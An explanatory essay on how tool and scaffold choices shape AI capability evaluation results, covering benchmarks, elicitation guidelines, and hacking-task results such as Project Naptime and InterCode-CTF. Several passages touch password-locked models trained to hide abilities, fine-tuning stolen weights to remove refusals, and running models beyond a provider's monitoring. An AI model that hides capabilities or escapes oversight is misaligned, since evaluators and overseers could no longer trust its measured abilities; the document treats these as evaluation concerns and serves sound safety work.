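# Which tools to grant in AI capability tests: the product as deployed or the strongest plausible setup

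## What does a capability claim say about tools?

An AI capability test, also called an evaluation, measures how well an AI model performs a set of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or answering chemistry questions. Companies use the results to choose products, forecasters use them to track how fast the field is moving, and developers and regulators use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Before the test, someone has to decide whether the model may search the web, run programs or use specialist software, and the same model can score very differently depending on that decision.

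Testers can choose a model's tools in two ways. In the as-deployed configuration, they give the model the tools that a named product gives its users on a given date. In the maximal configuration, they look for the strongest setup that a specified person, such as an expert customer or a criminal with some money, could plausibly put together. Someone buying the product mostly needs as-deployed results, while someone worried about misuse mostly needs maximal ones.

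### The parts of a test

The model in these tests is usually a large language model, which is a mathematical function, fixed by training, that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or load a web page itself, so it has to write a request for a tool to do so. A tool is anything outside the model that the model can call or operate, such as a web browser, a command line (a text window for typing commands to a computer) or another program.

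The program that connects the model to its tools is called the scaffold, or often the harness. It sends the model the task and descriptions of the available tools. The model might respond with a request to run code, in which case the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The scaffold also determines which old output to drop when the text grows too long, and whether to try again after an error. For this reason Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a test of an "agent" (a model working through a task over many steps) as a test of the model and the scaffold together.

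A configuration consists of the tools, scaffold, settings and budgets. Elicitation is the search for a configuration that brings out the model's best performance. Evaluators may rewrite the instructions, add tools, change the scaffold or train the model a little further. Researchers call any such improvement made after the model's initial training a post-training enhancement.

The last term, capability threshold, comes from safety policy. It is the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. Many AI developers have published documents that commit them to stronger precautions once their models reach such a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these documents.

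### An incomplete sentence

A hypothetical coding model solves 20% of a set of software repair tasks when it has no tools and can only read the code and write a fix without testing it. The product built on the model includes a command line, so the model can run its fix and see what breaks, and it solves 45%. When a user also connects a debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its internal state, the model solves 60%.

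This model can't solve half of the tasks with the product as sold, but it can with the user's debugger. Its weights are the same in both cases, so we can't say whether it can solve half of the tasks without naming the configuration.

The run without tools is one configuration among many. Some program still presents the task, caps the length of the reply and extracts the answer, so the 20% isn't simply the model's "own" ability, with the rest counted as help. If the developer trained the model to work at a command line, taking the command line away also puts the model in a rather unnatural position. The result without tools is still useful for some comparisons.

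Real scores raise the same difficulty. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers take a single published score in three ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about the agent that somebody might deploy. It argues that only the last reading is well defined, because the model and the scaffold produced the score together. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. The effect is not always so large. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how much the scaffold affected it.

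The scaffold can even perform most of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares a scaffold that carries out every critical step, leaving the model to fill in templates, with one that leaves everything to the model. The first setup is common in shipped products and produces high average scores, but it makes different models look alike. The paper concludes that a number quoted without its level of scaffolding "is not interpretable".

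### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers have drawn a related distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve because nothing stands in her way. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, because she has the training and has served many times. On one view, specific ability is general ability plus the opportunity to use it. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) takes up J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" may refer to the ability, the opportunity, or both.

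This helps with some cases in AI, such as a product whose filter blocks every harmful answer. The filter removes the opportunity but does not change the model's general ability, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter also gets that ability.

Kittle's second distinction concerns the range of circumstances in which an ability works. Two of his characters can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but one can do it only while listening to a particular song, and the other can do it to any music. Similarly, one model might reach 60% only with a single brand of debugger, while another reaches 60% with any debugger. A maximal claim would be the same for both models, because it concerns only the best case, even though the first model would fall short of 60% for a customer who uses a different debugger.

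The tennis comparison is imperfect because a racquet lets the player use a skill she already has, whereas a calculator does the sum itself. A model probably deserves little credit for a calculator's arithmetic when we compare it with another model, but it hardly matters which part did the sum when we judge what harm somebody could do with the combined system.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

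Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* in 2023. In it, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues set out a three-way division for AI systems based on affordances, the resources and opportunities to act that a system has in its environment, such as tools, internet access and computing time.

A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system with no internet connection may therefore have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual one. Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current situation. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided,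 but with a web browser it could find an online calculator and get the sum right. Six-digit addition is then a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

The as-deployed configuration corresponds most closely to contextual capabilities, since it fixes the affordances that a product provides on a given date. However, a product with a browser may well find an online calculator during the test and use it to get a sum right. An as-deployed score therefore covers contextual capabilities and any reachable ones that the system gets to within its budget of time and steps.

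The maximal configuration has no exact counterpart. "Reachable" covers affordances that the system could gain for itself, while the maximal configuration also includes those that people give it. Sharkey and colleagues do warn that users could give a deployed system novel scaffolding. "Absolute" is too broad, because it allows any affordances, including ones that no actual person could afford or build. The maximal configuration includes only what a specified actor could plausibly assemble.

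Sharkey and colleagues count certain prompts (the text given to a model as instructions) and searchable document stores as parts of the system. On their account, adding the manual for some hacking software to a system's standing prompt may change its absolute capabilities, whereas connecting the software itself changes its affordances. The word "configuration" covers both kinds of addition, so the tester doesn't have to classify each one.

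### The two claims in symbols

Write S(m, c) for the score of model m in configuration c on some fixed set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same notation, B(M, H), for the score of a model under a harness. If d is the product's configuration on a given date, the as-deployed claim concerns a single quantity:

S(m, d)

For the maximal claim, let C be the set of all configurations that the specified actor could plausibly assemble. The claim concerns the highest score anywhere in that set:

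S*(m, C) = the maximum of S(m, c) over every c in C

In the invented example, S(m, d) is 45%. If the actor is a user who could get the debugger, S*(m, C) is at least 60%. It may be higher, since nobody has tried every other debugger, or two tools together, or the same debugger with better instructions.

That "at least" is unavoidable. Evaluators can test only finitely many configurations, c₁ to cₙ, out of a set that is for practical purposes endless. The best of the ones they tested cannot exceed the best of all:

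the highest of S(m, c₁), …, S(m, cₙ) ≤ S*(m, C)

A finite set of tests therefore yields a lower bound on the maximum, but only if the tested configurations belong to C. If the evaluators used an expensive private tool the actor could never obtain, their result might overstate what that actor could do.

Sampling error also complicates the bound. The true score S is an average over all possible tasks and runs, but testers see only a sample. With 100 independent tasks and a true rate of 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Picking the best of many measurements adds an upward bias. If 20 configurations all had a true rate of 60% and each was tested independently on 100 tasks, the highest measured score would be near 69% on average, purely by luck. Retesting the highest-scoring configuration on fresh tasks removes this bias.

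### Why switching on every tool may not reach the maximum

Evaluators cannot skip the search by giving the model every available tool at once, because adding a tool to a particular configuration can lower S. A perfect user of tools could ignore the ones it did not need, but real models can do worse when given extra tools. Enlarging the set C, by contrast, can never lower S*, because the old configurations are still available.

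*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) isolates the effect by asking models the same questions with and without a related tool that the questions did not require. With the tool available, the models no longer gave 1,056 answers that they had given without it. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, but the models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they needed it. The wording of the instructions is therefore as much a part of the configuration as the tool.

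Adding tools can also lower performance. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library for scientific problems from 100 tools to 500 did not consistently help, and in some setups it lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which displace the right tool when the software searches for a match. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Evaluators looking for the strongest setup therefore have to test smaller sets of tools as well as the full set.

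### "It can" and "it cannot"

The two sorts of claim need different evidence. To show that a model can solve at least half of the repair tasks for some actor, an evaluator needs one configuration in C where it reliably does so. The debugger run is enough, provided that the grading was sound and the model had not simply memorised the answers. An inability claim, that the model cannot do this, covers every configuration in C, so one configuration where the model reliably solves half refutes it. Testers who had tried only the bare model and the product's command line would have seen scores of 20% and 45%, and might have reported in good faith that the model could not solve half, although it could with a debugger.

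Sharkey and colleagues write that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. They hoped that studying models' internal workings would eventually help, but in 2023 they considered that science to be in its infancy.

An inability claim is much easier to support when it names its configuration. An ordinary test can check the claim that "with the product's command line as of 1 March, the model solves fewer than half of these tasks", subject only to sampling error. A reader who drops the configuration turns this into a claim about the model with any tools, which the test doesn't support. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. A customer who reads that the model "can" solve 60% of the tasks with a debugger, and buys the product without one, will get 45%.

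Claims that a model falls below a capability threshold are usually broad inability claims, at least when the concern is misuse, because an attacker need not stick to the product's tools. Such claims can't be proved directly, so they have to rest on how hard the evaluators searched and whether they had advantages that an attacker would lack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts that such an advantage could justify the claim in principle, but considers it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important threats or failed to bring out what models could do. Evaluators also lose the advantage once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public or stolen, because attackers can then try nearly everything the evaluators could.

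## How much do added tools change a test result?

Adding tools has changed models' scores by anything from nothing to most of the scale. The large jumps mostly come from tests where the plain setup lacked something the task needed or something the developer had trained the model to rely on. When both setups are competent and have a command line, the difference is usually a few percentage points. Very few experiments change only the tools, so most published gaps reflect several changes at once.

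### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024 METR tried to estimate how much a modest effort could improve an existing model. It assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word) per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and scores had levelled off by that point.

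The agents ran on four scaffolds, which METR had developed over about a year:

- The basic scaffold let the model run shell commands and Python programs, and picked the model's requests out of ordinary text.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- The "all tools" scaffold added file editing, web browsing, image viewing and structured reasoning, along with new prompts and various repairs.
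- The most elaborate scaffold kept all of this and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, then chose one of them.

METR first kept the basic scaffold and changed the version of GPT-4. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release solved 30%. METR then kept that release and changed the scaffold. With the most elaborate scaffold, the model solved 38%. The 30% and 38% figures each had a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. If the two measurements were independent, the interval for the difference would run from roughly zero to 16 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain.

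This result is now historical, since it concerns 2023 models, and it is weaker evidence about tools than it appears. Every agent in the series had a command line and Python, so there was no run without tools. Browsing and file editing were added along with better prompts and bug fixes, and the reward model is a method for choosing between actions, not a tool. The 8 points therefore reflect the combined effect of all these changes on an agent that could already run programs.

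METR also tried two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library. In ReAct, the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Both agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, even though METR had adapted them to its own systems. An evaluator who had used either ready-made agent would have underestimated GPT-4 without noticing.

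The numbers could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is probably too low and the estimated effect of OpenAI's training too high. It also included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. But METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and it left many known techniques untried, so someone with the model's weights might have scored well above 38%.

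### Expressing a gain as training compute

Percentage points are awkward to compare across tests, because 8 points on METR's tasks may be harder or easier to gain than 8 points on a mathematics exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and defined it in four steps:

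1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p\* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a plain model scores 40% on a test and 50% with a search engine, and a plain model needs five times as much training compute to reach 50%. The search engine's compute-equivalent gain on that test is then 5. The definition assumes that every model in the comparison uses its training compute as efficiently as possible.

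Davidson and colleagues had no budget for experiments, so they worked from published results. Toolformer, one of their main cases, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and no tools. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3:

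C′ / C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, so a model without tools would presumably need more compute than GPT-3 to match it. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

The same model's gain varied widely by task. On a set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat only a smaller plain model, OPT with 66 billion parameters, which gives a gain of more than 7. On translation, it did not improve significantly even though it had a translation tool, so the gain was about 1.

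Davidson and colleagues surveyed enhancements that included tools, prompts and methods for picking the best of many answers. Most had gains above 5, and some were above 20. The estimates for tools don't always isolate the effect of the tool. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, the figure of about 13 comes from training the model on eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing, so it measures the effect of more training with the browser rather than the effect of having one. Another figure for WebGPT, over 220, combines the effects of the browser and of choosing the best of several answers.

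Davidson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families with different training data, so some of the difference between them may not come from tools. If the larger model was trained inefficiently, a well-trained one could have matched the enhanced model with less compute, so the estimate would be too high. Researchers who invent an enhancement also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where it does well.

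The more basic difficulty is that the gain depends on how well both the tool and extra training work. On a test where larger plain models hardly improve, a small benefit from a tool corresponds to an enormous amount of training compute. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to one mathematics benchmark, they got a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, and said that some estimates from this method looked implausibly high. If no plain model can do the task, the gain has no meaning. For example, one GPT-4 system in their survey operated laboratory robots to run chemistry experiments, which a text-only model can't do at any size.

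I would therefore apply "more than 20" only to Toolformer's results on those tests. It doesn't imply that a calculator and a search engine made a small model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Forecasters sometimes convert these gains into months or years of progress, which adds further assumptions.

### Two hacking tests with low published scores

The clearest early cases of a better setup overturning a published conclusion come from cybersecurity. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included tasks on finding and triggering flaws in small computer-generated programs. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that language models had "a ways to go" before they did well on these tasks. The test showed the model a program's source code and required a single answer in a fixed format. The model could not run anything or write out its reasoning.

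Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically hard, since human researchers form guesses and test them. Their system, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to submit an answer for automatic checking. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt and make several independent attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "Buffer Overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "Advanced Memory Corruption" tests.

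Those headline figures compare one attempt in Meta's setup with up to 20 attempts in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt 20 times, which allows a fairer comparison on the Buffer Overflow tests:

| Model | Original setup, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
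| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, so the rest of its improvement came from the Naptime setup. On these tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to chain several tool calls without a mistake. But part of the problem was their prompt, which did not say that the task involved exploiting a flaw. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

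On the memory corruption tests, the tools had a smaller effect than the headline result suggests. Glazunov and Brand had also changed the test environment to detect crashes more consistently, which helped models in the original setup too. They also found that many of the programs had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in the original setup with better crash detection and 0.55 with Naptime, with 20 attempts each. With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.22) than without it (0.27).

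InterCode-CTF has a similar history. In each of its 100 "capture the flag" exercises, which are at about high-school level, the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the benchmark's original 2023 paper. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, or 29%, and in September another team reached 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, a system it had equipped with special interactive tools. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then solved 81 of 85, or 95% (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

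These four results used different models, numbers of attempts and sets of tasks, so the rise from 29% to 95% does not measure what tools add. The Palisade team's runs allow a better comparison. With the benchmark's original agent design, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks when it had ten attempts at each. With the improved design and only five attempts, the same model solved 79, a large gain from changes that took the team a matter of weeks. The team reached 81 by letting a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plans.

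Very little of it seems to have come from the extra tools. Turtayev and colleagues took their best agent and undid one change at a time:

- Without the additional software packages, it solved 78 tasks instead of 81.
- With 10 turns per task instead of 30, it solved 77.
- Without OpenAI's "structured output" feature, which keeps the model's commands in a valid format, it solved 73.

The team also left out EnIGMA's interactive tools and still outperformed EnIGMA. They credited most of the improvement to the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action. Removing one part at a time can understate what it contributes, because the remaining parts may compensate for its absence, and all of these agents still had a command line. Even so, the result suggests that a model with a working command line benefits more from space to reason and a reliable way to issue commands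 than from additional programs.

Memorised answers may have contributed too. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. They could not determine how much of the benchmark had been in the models' training data.

### Commercial coding agents against a simple loop

By 2026 almost any serious test of an agent included a command line, so the open question was whether a more refined scaffold still made much difference. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length, in human working time, of tasks the model completes about half the time. People often objected that METR used its own general-purpose scaffolds, when AI companies had put far more work into their coding products.

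METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested that objection. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, with the same model in METR's plain ReAct loop. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. METR resampled its results many times to see how much of any difference was luck. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been somewhat better, but neither difference was significant. Earlier METR trials with other Anthropic and OpenAI models had found no major improvement from the commercial products.

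Some possible reasons can be seen in the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly. Companies design these products for people who check and correct the work, but METR's tasks run unattended.

METR checked whether the products had run out of tokens, and quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. However, its versions of the two products were a little rough, and it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might suit Codex better. METR doubted that this variant would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be sizeable.

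*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study from the 2026 ICML conference, found something similar. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest of those differences was clearly distinguishable from chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token budget, a setup that uses fewer tokens could therefore score much higher than one that otherwise performs about as well. Success rates don't stay this close on every benchmark. The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 that Zhang and colleagues cite differ by more than 9 points.

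### A large gap with no added tools

The most widely discussed gap of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness minimal and uses the same one for every company's models.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction.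 The score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model showed an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness, where the model carries forward only notes that it chooses to keep, with a "Provider Adapter" harness that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

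| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two most widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Neither harness gave the model a code interpreter or any other outside tool. The gap of 36 to 80 points came entirely from differences in what the model could retain. The better configuration also cost less at every level.

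For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap was about 30 points. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the model at 100%, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this required the provider adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted score was already at the ceiling, so any improvement on the standard harness was bound to narrow the gap. The drop from 37 points to 30 therefore doesn't show that the newer model depends less on its setup.

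The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, which puts it slightly behind Astra.

That page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but it doesn't label the harness, so it's hard to judge progress over time from it. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that OpenAI's 99.9% depended on the setup, but its headline goes too far, since the newer model scored eight times as high as the older one under identical conditions.

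François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were available to every customer and had not been developed for this benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he concedes "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but says he would tolerate this if they report the settings and the cost.

### Has training narrowed the gap?

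The large gaps in these experiments appeared when the more limited setup withheld something basic. Meta's test stopped models from running a program or writing out their reasoning, and ARC Prize's standard harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models had learned to use. Once an agent can run commands, see the results and remember what it did, further additions have usually made much less difference. Specialist tools could be an exception in fields where a command line can't replace them, such as laboratory work, but the software tests here provide little evidence about that.

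How much tools help also depends on the model's own ability, but not in a consistent direction. On the corrected memory corruption tests, with 20 attempts, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.32 to 0.55 but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.32 to 0.39. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. But on ARC-AGI-3, the poor harness lowered GPT-6 Astra's score least when the model reasoned most, so extra reasoning can partly make up for a bad setup.

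Developers now train models extensively to call tools, and one might expect this to make scaffolds less important. In the notation of the previous section, the gap for a model m is

G(m) = S(m, elaborate) − S(m, basic)

and training narrows the gap if G is smaller after training than before. METR's 2024 experiment supplies three of the four scores needed to check this. The raw GPT-4 scored 5% with the basic scaffold, and the trained one scored 30% with the basic scaffold and 38% with the elaborate one. METR didn't run the raw model with the elaborate scaffold. If it would have scored 25% there, training cut the gap from 20 points to 8. If it would have scored 8%, training widened the gap from 3 points to 8.

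The 2026 results are consistent with some narrowing. A plain loop performed about as well as Claude Code, perhaps because Opus 4.5 had learned in training to plan and recover from errors without a scaffold prompting it to. But the results would look much the same if elaborate scaffolds had never helped much on METR's tasks.

Training can also make a model more dependent on a particular setup. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in context, and that its products do the same. A harness that removes this reasoning tests the model under conditions that were rare in its training. My guess is that training has reduced how much a clever scaffold adds to an agent that already works, and has increased how much a model's score drops outside the setup its developer trained it for. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training two versions of one model, with and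 without retained reasoning, and running both on each harness.

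## What could a user or attacker plausibly add?

Most of the improvements in these experiments came from things almost anyone could add, such as a command line, a debugger or a better way of keeping notes. A tester looking for the strongest setup still has to decide where to stop, because someone with enough money could add nearly anything, including new tools written by a team of hired engineers. To define "plausible", the tester has to specify who is adding the tools and what resources that person has.

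### From a person to a set of configurations

The tester first names an actor, such as a hospital's IT department, a pair of criminals or an intelligence agency, and writes down the actor's budget, skill, time and access to the model. Everything the actor could assemble within those limits belongs to C, the set of allowed configurations. The tester then searches C for the best configuration using practice tasks, and measures that configuration on fresh tasks.

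Access has the largest effect on what belongs in the set:

| Access | What the actor can add |
|---|---|
| Chat product | Instructions, documents and any outside tools the product accepts |
| Developer interface | The actor's own scaffold and tools, and large numbers of automated attempts |
| Fine-tuning service | All of the above, plus further training on the actor's own examples, within the company's rules |
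| Stolen or public weights | Any change at all, including training that removes the model's refusals |

With the first three kinds of access, the company can watch what the actor does and close the account, but an actor who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the company can't monitor them.

The budget determines how many attempts the actor can afford, and it is easy to underestimate an attacker here. Suppose an attacker has $5,000 and each attempt costs $10. That pays for 500 attempts at a single target. A tester with the same $5,000 and 100 test tasks can afford only 5 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be

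1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

while the tester would see a success on about 5% of the tasks. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and failed attempts on a live target may raise an alarm. Even so, a tester who wants to match this attacker must either spend far more than $5,000 or estimate from a few attempts what many would achieve.

The actor's skill determines which tools they can install and operate, and whether they can tell a correct result from a wrong one that is stated confidently. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists agent scaffolds and groups of model copies that criticise each other's answers among its elicitation methods. Setting up either takes some programming ability. Time also matters, because people keep finding better techniques. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes brought out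 a model's hidden capabilities long after its release.

Loosening any of these limits can raise the best achievable score but never lower it, so a low score under a hobbyist's limits doesn't rule out a high score under an intelligence agency's.

### Which failures should the tester fix?

C contains far more configurations than anyone can try, even for a modest actor. To address this, METR published guidelines in 2024 for estimating the score a model could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work.

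The tester begins with the best scaffold and tools available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and read their output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. Meta's original hacking test would not have met this minimum because it didn't let the model reason or run programs. The tester then runs practice tasks, reads the transcripts of the failures, and sorts the failures into what METR calls spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.

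A model's failure to find a fact on a web page is spurious if its instructions give the wrong syntax for the browser, or if it keeps responding that it has no internet access. Such failures have little to do with the model's ability, and a small correction would work on nearly every task. The tester fixes spurious failures even in the final test, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.

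If the browser works but the model misunderstands the technical material on the page, the failure is real, because nobody knows an easy fix. METR also counts a tool problem as real if the ideal tool would take a lot of work to design or build. The tester tries to overcome real failures on the practice tasks but does not correct any that appear in the final test.

The page might also have an unusual layout that the browser garbles. METR treats this as a trade-off rather than a bug, because a few lines of special code would fix only that site, and the next set of tasks would involve other sites with other quirks. A model that overuses one tool is a similar case, since telling it to hold back may make it neglect the tool when it needs it. The tester can either patch such problems in the final test or work on them during practice and accept whatever remains.

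Practice can end once the tester has dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the five most important ones if new kinds keep appearing. The tester then declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and do not expect another team to do much better. METR suggests having another team try, to check this. On InterCode-CTF, the declaration would have failed that check, because Palisade's redesigned agent solved nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-4o had with the original design.

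METR also suggests a check that uses a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If testers can't elicit the ability without the password, their method is too weak. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques.

METR based its recommendations on its experience of testing models and described them as informed and reasoned guesses. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. It also had not shown by experiment that failures fall into these groups, or that each group responds to fixes as it expected.

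The sorting of failures also depends on the actor more than is explicit in the guidelines. A tester with two weeks can't build a tool that takes three months, but a well-funded group could. A tester who sorts the failures before choosing an actor may therefore leave problems unfixed that the actor would have solved.

### Giving testers an advantage

Testers can make up for an incomplete search by having more access to the model than attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, call this "asymmetrical provision of affordances". Testers get a version of the model without safety training and may fine-tune it, while the public gets only a monitored interface. If skilled testers with this access can't make the model do something harmful, attackers with less access and no more skill probably can't either.

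This deliberately takes the tester outside C, which would be a mistake in a claim about what the attacker can do. For an inability claim, overstating the attacker's abilities errs on the safe side. If c₁ to cₙ are the configurations the evaluators tried, the argument needs

the highest of S(m, c₁), …, S(m, cₙ) ≥ S*(m, C)

where the right-hand side is the best score the attacker could reach. Nobody can measure that directly, so the evaluators have to argue for the inequality by comparing their own people and resources with the attacker's.

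*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical "red team", a group that plays the attacker, of 100 full-time contractors. The team would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try the same thing, and its members would probably be more skilled. But headcount is a rather weak measure, because the search for the best configuration depends on the single best idea, and one gifted attacker might have an idea that 100 ordinary contractors miss.

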